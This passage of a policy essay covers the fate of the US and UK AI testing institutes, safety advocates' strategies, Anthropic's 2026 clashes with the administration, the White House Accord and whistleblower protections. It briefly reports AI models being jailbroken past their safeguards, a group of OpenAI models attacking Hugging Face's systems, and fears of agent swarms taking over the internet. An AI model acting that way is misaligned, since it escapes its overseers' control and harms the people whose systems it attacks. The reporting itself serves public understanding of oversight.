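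The narrower scope affected some researchers more than others. Evaluators who tested models for hacking skills could carry on much as before, but researchers who studied whether hiring software discriminated against women lost their place in the programme. Describing their work differently would not have got it back, because NIST had asked its partners to drop fairness as a skill.

There is little evidence on whether CAISI still has influence. Reuters says that it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models on national security grounds. CAISI, which is part of the department, may have supplied some of the evidence, but no public account shows that it did. Its findings could be having more effect than ever inside the government without anyone outside being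 able to tell.

Outsiders can no longer check whether the centre's evaluators are reporting exactly what they find. The evaluators may be doing so, and there is no sign that anyone has altered a result.

### Two readings of the move towards the White House

Critics see a loss of independence. They told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter and mute findings to please the AI industry. Even before the move, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that staff losses and the administration's openness to outside interests had undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Critics can cite Burns's removal and the publication halt, since in both cases White House officials reportedly overruled or bypassed the people who were supposed to run the centre.

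The more hopeful reading starts with how weak the centre was before the move. The June order had given the classified testing process to other agencies. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to AI decisions. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is serious, because an independent evaluation has no influence if no decision-maker reads it. Birx, for example, gained a lot from working in the White House, including the chance to rewrite the CDC's guidance on testing.

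So far, the evidence better supports the first reading. The centre has already stopped publishing and has no permanent director, while the extra money is still only a hope. But the move is recent, and a budget request for 2028 could change this assessment. More money alone would not answer the critics, because a centre whose staff answered to political appointees might run many more tests and still publish none of them.

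It is also unclear whether the government was still hostile by this point. In early 2025, officials cared little for the institute's work and nearly cut it. In 2026 they wanted the work badly enough to bring it under closer control. One of the main aims of reframing was to prepare a dismissive government to see the value of testing, and it may have succeeded. The evaluators then faced officials who valued their findings and wanted to keep them.

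### Britain's institute

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name about four months before the United States did, and narrowed the institute's work in much the same way. It had founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

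According to the Associated Press, the US centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends some 60 times as much relative to its economy.

It has also kept publishing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarised two years of testing and said that the institute's researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. This was unwelcome to the companies whose cooperation the institute needs. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, the model whose successors worried American officials two months later.

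Under the "security" label, the UK institute also kept supporting research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers, supported by partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. That first round was about twice the US centre's annual budget. Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks did not include a loss of human control over AI, but the UK institute treats it as a security problem, so its staff could keep studying it under the new label.

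### Whether the name or the control did the damage

These two histories suggest that losing the word "safety" did limited harm. Britain's institute kept publishing after losing it, and CAISI published for a year after its first renaming. CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026, about two months after Lutnick invited the White House officials to share control. Cairncross was one of those officials and one of the people who ordered the stop. The centre was renamed CAISSI after publication had ended, so the new name could not have affected it.

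The timing is not proof, because models became much more dangerous that spring and officials might have ordered the same halt through the Commerce Department. But Britain's institute was studying the same generation of models and found results it could release. The comparison is limited because British ministers were never hostile to the institute and have fewer leading AI companies to protect. Still, the British case shows that a testing body can keep publishing after this kind of renaming when its government wants it to.

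Renaming an institute can still do damage if its mission changes too. Britain removed work on bias from its institute's remit when it took "safety" out of the name. In the United States, NIST told its partners to drop fairness about three months before the renaming. Researchers offered a new name should therefore ask to see the institute's new duties, which may matter much more than the name.

An institute also needs more than distance from politicians. Neither the British nor the American institute had a legal right to publish, and what each released depended on what the people above it wanted. Britain's is part of a ministry, so ministers could stop its reports at least as easily as the White House stopped those of CAISI, the American centre. CAISI belonged to a standards agency with a long reputation for neutral measurement, but that reputation did not protect it.

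Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for a law making the US centre a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would make the centre harder to close and perhaps harder to move. It would not have prevented the June order unless it also required publication, as the 1990 climate law does for the National Climate Assessment. Congress could exempt details that would help an attacker and require the centre to disclose each use of the exemption.

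## How AI safety advocates outside government adapted

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many of the think tanks, campaigns and research groups working on AI safety had prepared to advise a different president. The policy writer Anton Leicht explains in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that some had tailored their message to the Biden administration and others had leaned left from the start. AI became a major political subject only under Biden, so most of these groups had never dealt with a change of the party in power.

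Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day. At the Paris summit in February, JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. That October David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, likewise accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was frightening the public into accepting rules that would suit it.

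The accusation seems plausible because a company with a large safety team can meet strict testing rules more cheaply than a start-up can. An official who believes it will expect Anthropic to warn about AI whether or not AI is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule, the company's warnings should hardly change his mind about the danger.

Other Republicans distrusted the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites Senator Ted Cruz, who accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Kraus concedes that people sometimes use "AI safety" to cover misinformation and diversity. He also notes that France turned against strict AI rules in 2023, partly to protect its own start-ups. Advocates who won over Republicans would still have faced governments afraid of falling behind.

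### What advocates tried

Many groups began to present AI risk as a matter of national security and competition with China. Leicht found that most proposals now included a passage on beating China or securing American leadership. Reasoning models released in late 2024 had convinced many advocates that transformative AI might arrive during Trump's term, so they thought this was the only government they would have a chance to persuade. Some groups had little to rewrite because they already worked on hacking or biological weapons.

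Others looked for conservative allies on narrower issues. A Republican who dislikes federal regulation may still want to protect children from chatbots, keep workers from being replaced, and defend their state's right to pass its own laws. Leicht, who is sceptical of most attempts to court Republicans, thinks jobs are an issue worth pursuing because Trump's movement is committed to the American worker.

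A third group wanted to mobilise the public. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" in a report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, came from environmental policy. He said he had learned from the climate movement not to let industry set the narrative. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices after a brief, small protest had left him frustrated.

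Critics of this approach fear that the public would steer the movement away from its founders' goals. Leicht expects a mass movement to end up with unworkable proposals, and thinks fringe protesters would embarrass moderate organisations. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works for an AI company, doubts that safety researchers and other opponents of AI agree on enough facts to set priorities, and cites data centres' water use as an example.

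Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, replies that technical experts underestimate how well the public can follow complex subjects. She also argues that an unpopular protest can help moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and annoyed the public, but her organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. She accepts that violence can discredit a whole movement. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist from the group Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

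Independent testing organisations tried to produce evidence that either party could use. METR, a Californian non-profit, began as a team that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Apollo Research, in London, studies whether models deceive the people who run them. Their findings don't depend on who is in power, but they rely on the companies they test for access to models.

### Leicht's case against flattery

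Leicht argues that advocates lose credibility when they obviously change their message. Officials can tell when a group that spent years calling for regulation suddenly adopts "America First" rhetoric. They may have seen its staff as fairly neutral experts before, but afterwards they see them as clumsy political operators.

Advocates who adopt Republican language to win Republicans over also lose support among Democrats. Republicans will believe an advocate has changed sides only if she gives something up to do it, and that usually includes her standing with Democrats. The worst outcome, which Leicht also thinks is the most likely, is that a group fails to influence Republicans but sounds so much like them that Democrats reject it too.

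His third objection is that if staff drop every idea the current Congress would reject, they will have nothing ready for the next one. They may also lend their authority to policies they oppose. In 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's limits on exporting AI chips and justified this with the same talk of winning the AI race that safety groups had been repeating for months.

Leicht does not want advocates to avoid Republicans altogether. His advice depends on the subject.

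| Fit with the administration's aims | Subjects, according to Leicht |
|---|---|
| Strong | Competition with China, American-led progress, the dangers of overregulation |
| Worth building | Effects on jobs, trusted manufacturing |
| Weak | Treaties with China, close work with the EU, extensive oversight of AI companies, liability, copyright, AI ethics |

The obvious reply is that there may be no time to wait for a friendlier government. Leicht admits that readers who expect an extremely rapid take-off in AI might be justified in dismissing most of his argument. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Let *x* be the chance that the most important decisions come before January 2029, when the next president takes office. Suppose courting Republicans adds 2 units of influence when they hold the White House and costs 6 when Democrats do, and each party has an even chance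 of winning in 2028. After 2029 the strategy then loses 2 units on average, so it pays overall when

2*x* − 2(1 − *x*) > 0,

or when *x* exceeds 50%. If courtship gains only half a unit, as someone with Leicht's doubts might expect, *x* must exceed about 85%. Advocates who disagree about strategy may therefore be disagreeing about how soon AI will transform the world, or about whether Republicans will believe them.

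A second reply is that advocates may not be able to keep the neutral reputation Leicht values. In September 2026 several officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has sent many people into AI safety. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left. A safety group with many such people on its staff will look partisan to these officials however carefully it words its proposals.

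### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The alliance with conservatives had its best result in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Republicans had put the ban in the bill, and Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the ban the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Under Cruz's Senate version, states that enforced AI laws risked losing broadband grants.

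Opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the ban would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. She appeared at an online event with Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, and the attorneys general of their two states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* also describes letters that hundreds of organisations and officials signed in late June.

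Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws, then abandoned the deal because of "problems with the language". Early on July 1, she and Cantwell led an amendment to remove the ban, which the Senate passed 99 to 1. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws, while others objected to the threat to internet grants.

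The vote count exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed. The only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, according to PBS News. But the ban's supporters still lost to members of their own party as well as to Democrats.

AI safety groups belonged to this coalition, but senators were mostly defending children, consumers and their states' powers, and few needed an opinion on whether AI might escape human control. Safety advocates still got what they wanted, because states could keep legislating. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode, an AI advocacy group, was one of the bill's sponsors.

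By November 2025, Republicans had resumed the federal effort to preempt state AI laws and were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since then (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). In the spring of 2026, officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills, Platformer reports.

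A more tempting offer came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants a permanent testing centre, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) says the bill would also write existing federal programmes into law. One safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Advocates have to decide whether a modest federal law is worth suspending stronger state ones. They may get better terms after the Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election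 result could lead to a federal standard.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was a target of the administration and one of the loudest advocates for regulation. Its quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons began when it refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models under its contract. Around the start of March 2026, the company was labeled a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it.

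Within two months the White House was working on guidance to help agencies get around that label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials wanted access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7 but declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on April 17 for talks that both sides described warmly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

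Refusing had been expensive, but Anthropic kept its access to government. Like the irreplaceable specialist in Hirschman's scheme, the company had something that officials could not easily get elsewhere. Officials would probably have stopped talking to a small non-profit that refused the same demand. There is no sign that Anthropic's refusal changed how the Pentagon uses AI.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

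The truce was short. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and warned him that users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei and told him to expect a letter.

The letter required Anthropic to get US approval before any foreign national used either model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). A company with users around the world presumably could not check everyone's nationality overnight. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Amodei called back when he realised he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

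Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, and the company made more. Agency heads gradually approved them, and the models returned on July 1. CAISI therefore had a documented influence on when the order ended.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Officials said Anthropic released Fable despite knowing about the weakness, while the company said the government had explicitly approved the release. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, which makes it harder to explain why only Anthropic lost its products.

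Part of the explanation is personal. In Axios' *They screwed us*, one official said that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now regretted it. A person familiar with the administration's thinking complained that the company had at first dismissed Amazon's report, but a source close to Anthropic disputed this. Anthropic had also enlisted an outside expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". The expert may have been right about the software, but the choice of this person evidently made it harder for some officials to listen.

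The order set an awkward precedent for safety advocates. It showed that the government could take a dangerous model out of use within a day, which many of them had wanted. But the government had no published standard for doing so, and it had used the power against the company that warned most about AI. Amazon's report of a flaw led to a shutdown of nearly three weeks, so other companies may hesitate to report flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that even executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

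### Why the administration moved in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that would have left companies largely free to do as they liked. By early May, it was discussing government reviews of new models before their release. The most obvious explanation for the change is Mythos.

GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* says the model rattled the administration. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*, summarising New York Times reporting, dates the reversal to the announcement of Mythos and says officials worried about the political fallout from a damaging AI cyberattack. The NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software, so officials did not have to take Anthropic's word for what it could do. Anthropic's willingness to give up sales of its best product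 also answered Sacks's accusation better than any argument had, because a company inventing a danger to win favourable rules would be less likely to do so, though some sceptics could still call it marketing.

Sacks lost only some of his influence on AI policy when he left his White House post. He left in late March after reaching the 130-day limit on his temporary appointment (Mitchell 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then took over AI policy and were more open to oversight. But Sacks became co-chair of the president's science council and kept his access to Trump. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu 2026) reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected. The order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary and limited them to 30 days.

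Incidents of AI agents getting out of control help to explain what happened in September, but not the turn in the spring, because the worst incidents came after it. In July a group of OpenAI's models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

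Trump at first denied the problem. On September 14 he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put these fears in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was right that nothing prevented this, but a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, and Altman said the industry needed the government's help with international coordination.

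Public opinion made this position hard to hold. In 2025, a Pew survey had found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In another poll, 60% wanted the United States to slow down for safety even if China got ahead. Republicans in close races began to break with Trump's line, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said AI development had to slow down. Still, AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters cared about, so candidates had more reason to avoid sounding complacent than to demand a law.

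Campaigners' contribution to these opinions is harder to determine, because people had also heard about hacked companies, seen data centres going up near their homes and listened to AI executives predicting disaster. Campaigners also faced wealthy opponents. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured AI. The polls suggest that advocates had so far avoided the partisan divide they feared. Hashim and colleagues report that 17% of Trump's voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

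### The White House Accord

On September 29, two weeks after the "hoax" posts and five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes "four layers of controls and auditing" that bring in outside evaluators and give independent board members a supervisory role. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

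The voluntary safety pact's wording reflects the summer's incidents. The companies promised to work to stop their tools from trying to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended.

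The original text had no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

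Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, thinks the promises are stronger than they look because audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Directors who receive a damning audit and tell investors that all is well could face lawsuits. That is a real incentive, but it protects shareholders, and an AI accident may mostly hurt other people.

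The task force that oversees this work is divided. Curi says Bessent and Wiles favor some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, another of the task force's vice chairs, fear slowing the industry down. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Either reading is defensible, because the Accord's text mentions possible future laws without proposing any.

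### How much credit advocates deserve

Advocates outside government deserve little credit for the timing of the shift. No public account traces the June order or the Accord to a think tank's proposal or a protest. Reporters instead describe alarm about Mythos, two senior officials who took it seriously, a run of hacking incidents and an approaching election. The security framing may have helped officials act without admitting they had changed their minds, but they were responding to a model they could test themselves.

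The companies contributed more than the campaigners did. Anthropic's staff tested Mythos for hacking ability and its leaders decided to withhold it, so officials learned of the danger from a warning instead of an attack. Many people had joined companies like Anthropic to make such decisions. Without them, the government would probably still have become alarmed before long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, but it would have had less time to prepare.

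Advocates can more plausibly claim credit for the form of the government's response. Transformer credits insiders with helping to produce Biden's 2023 order and Britain's AI institute, and the White House reportedly looked to Britain's system when it planned its own reviews. The US testing centre already had trained evaluators and agreements with two companies, and it could revise those agreements and extend them to others. Independent testers had shown that outsiders could examine a frontier model, so companies could meet a request to hire an external auditor in four weeks. Many advocates wanted these measures to be compulsory, but they lost to Sacks on that point.

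The June episode shows the value of this earlier work. To judge Anthropic's repairs, officials in Washington needed people who knew how to attack a model and measure the result. CAISI had such people because a government that took AI safety seriously had started hiring them in 2023, and because the next government had renamed the centre instead of closing it.

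## Choosing a response in AI safety work

AI safety researchers can borrow from climate science and public health only where the politics works in the same way. In some respects it does. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that AI safety, like work on climate change, mainly lacks political will. He quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who thinks developers could remove much of the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals by doing about 40 known things, none of which seems very hard. But AI safety also differs from the other two fields in ways that affect how useful each response is.

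### Four differences from climate and health

A handful of companies hold much of the evidence about AI. They own the models, keep the records of training and testing, and employ many of the people who can interpret them. An evaluator who leaves government therefore loses more than a climate scientist, who can still use public temperature records. A company researcher who resigns also gives up her chance to influence a release from inside. Substitute bodies can't copy the evidence in advance, the way Harvard's library copied federal datasets. Dissent is riskier inside a company because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private employers. Rewording may win over an official, but it won't give researchers access to a company's records. However, *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, suggests that AI may be easier to control than climate change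 because it involves a few large companies rather than billions of emitters. The essay adds that restraint is harder to argue for in AI because people hope it will cure cancer, which nobody expected of fossil fuels.

Experts also disagree much more about the size of AI risk than about climate change, where campaigners could say that 97% of scientists agreed with them. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Opinions may well have changed since, because AI has advanced so far. Estimates from people who work on the problem also vary widely. Dahlgren cites 20% and 40% for an AI takeover, and over 90% for losing control if governments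 don't regulate.

Experts' disagreement about the chance of extinction from AI makes it easier for a hostile government to replace an adviser who resigns with a qualified person who sincerely agrees with it. Judges are more likely to defer to officials when experts are divided, and other scientists will contradict a public warning. A substitute body has no consensus to publish, but it can still publish measurements. Dissent works better if it concerns a record, such as a claim that a manager deleted a test result, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on the chance of extinction. Rewording becomes more useful, since people who disagree about extinction can still agree to measure a model's hacking skills.

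Time may also be short. Gun researchers waited 24 years for Congress to restore their funding, but many AI researchers expect the most important decisions within a few years. In the earlier illustration, an official needed a one-in-three chance of a friendlier successor to justify staying. If the successor has only an even chance of arriving in time to matter, she needs a two-in-three chance that the successor will be friendlier. Accommodation must then be justified more by the influence it preserves now. Lawsuits and new organisations become less useful unless someone starts them early, while briefings and public statements become more useful. Leaving a post that has influence today sacrifices more. Rewording is quick, but researchers have less time to correct any drift in their work.

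Researchers can also use urgency to justify almost anything. A researcher who is sure that everything depends on the next two years may accept any concession or break any promise, and she'll have little credibility left if she is wrong. She should check whether her choice would still look acceptable if AI developed half as fast as she expects.

Finally, few laws require anyone to test AI systems or publish the results. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, but legislators removed a provision on outside audits before the governor signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press. Researchers therefore have fewer violations to report or challenge in court. Officials who comply with one demand have no statute to cite against the next, and a government can easily change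 an institute's duties when it renames the institute. Someone who leaves can't rely on a legal duty to keep her project going. But legislators are still writing the first AI laws, so briefing them now may have more effect than trying to amend an old climate law.

### Options for four positions

A government evaluator should usually stay in her job as long as her results reach someone who can act on them. She has access to models that outsiders can't see, and in June 2026 the US testing centre's judgement helped decide when Anthropic's models could return. Calling the work "security" does little harm if the tests stay the same. If managers narrow the tests or hold back results, she should object in writing, then go to an inspector general or Congress. She should resign only as a last resort, because she would lose her access, but resigning is the right choice once staying means putting her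 name to something false.

An academic on public grants has less access and more freedom. She can adopt the government's vocabulary if her study passes the test for drift, and she should find a second funder before she needs one. If an agency cancels her grant, she can sue with others in the same position, as the Berkeley researchers did. Giving up the grant is her last option, though a tenured professor loses much less by doing so than an official loses by resigning. She keeps her job and can still publish, so she is often the best person to explain in public what government and company researchers can't. But companies may supply the models she studies, and can withdraw them.

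A company researcher can sometimes change the outcome directly, as Anthropic's testers did with Mythos. She should start with whoever decides on the release, then use the company's confidential reporting channel, then go to the authorities. Speaking out jointly with colleagues is safer than speaking out alone. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, whose seniority meant their employers could not easily dismiss them as troublemakers. She can resign publicly only once, though doing so may reach more people.

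An independent evaluator should get the right to publish into her contract before testing starts. She can then offer the same findings to both parties and to state governments. If the company won't agree, she can refuse the work and say why, so that others at least know not to rely on the company's claims. An advocate has no access to lose and more freedom to choose her subject. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job loss and 27% about AI escaping control. This is a good reason to start with jobs, but an advocate whose main concern is extinction should admit it, because her allies will feel used if they find out later.

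Each of them should write down a limit before anyone puts pressure on her.

| Position | Limit | Sign that she has crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | She won't sign an assessment that omits a result likely to change the reader's conclusion | The final version reaches a different conclusion from her draft and still carries her name |
| Academic on public grants | No funder or company approves her conclusions | She drops an experiment because of who might dislike the result |
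| Company researcher | She won't help release a model that has failed a test the company said it must pass | The company lowers the pass mark after seeing the score, and she keeps working on the release |
| Independent evaluator or advocate | A company or donor may ask her to remove dangerous details, but not unwelcome findings | She accepts a "short delay" with no end date |

### Legal protection for company staff

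Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, California protected employees who reported that their company had broken the law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes this gap, which SB 53 partly fills. The details below come mainly from LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about a model's risks or a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Companies have 15 days to report most such incidents, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when their company has broken no law. It is unclear how far that definition extends beyond a company's safety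 team.

The law counts a single incident as "catastrophic" only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

| Who reports, and what | Does SB 53 protect her? |
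|---|---|
| Any employee tells the attorney general that her company concealed a critical incident | Yes |
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial |
| A salesperson reports the same danger | Probably not |
| A contractor hired to attack the model reports it | No, unless a court treats her as an employee |
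| An outside evaluator reports it | No |
| A safety researcher reports a risk to 40 people | No, unless the company has also broken a law |
| A safety researcher reports that criminals could direct a model to attack hospitals | Probably not, because humans would be in charge |

She also has to tell the right person. The text on FindLaw lists the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, and a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not journalists. It also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports.

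The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and brief their directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press notes that a report accusing a director doesn't go to that director. An employee can use the channel if she believes her concern in good faith, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If the company discovers who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim even though she followed the procedure correctly.

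If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, she can sue. Once she shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without it. That is a better deterrent than the state's fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The most serious gap is that the company could still release the model on schedule, even if the employee keeps her job. The state emergency office has no clear power to make a company change course, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

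European law covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and former staff, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. But it applies to breaches of EU law, so it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. A researcher employed in San Francisco may also be unable to use it.

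A proposed US law would do more for Americans outside California. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that staff could take warnings about security flaws to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups support the bill and that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from speaking. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

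### Jacob Coxon's resignation

None of these protections covered the most widely read warning from an AI company employee. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI. On September 8, 2026, he resigned in a series of posts on X, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". SB 53 doesn't protect posts on X, and Coxon reported no violation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the race would make it do so.

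Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within two days. By Lichtenberg's count, Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Coxon was less senior than either, and his argument was much the same. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because the public had turned against data centres that spring. He also warns that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

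Coxon's former colleagues gave the public a better reason to listen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for corporate communications staff, argues that such agreement from current employees was harder for Anthropic to answer than the resignation.

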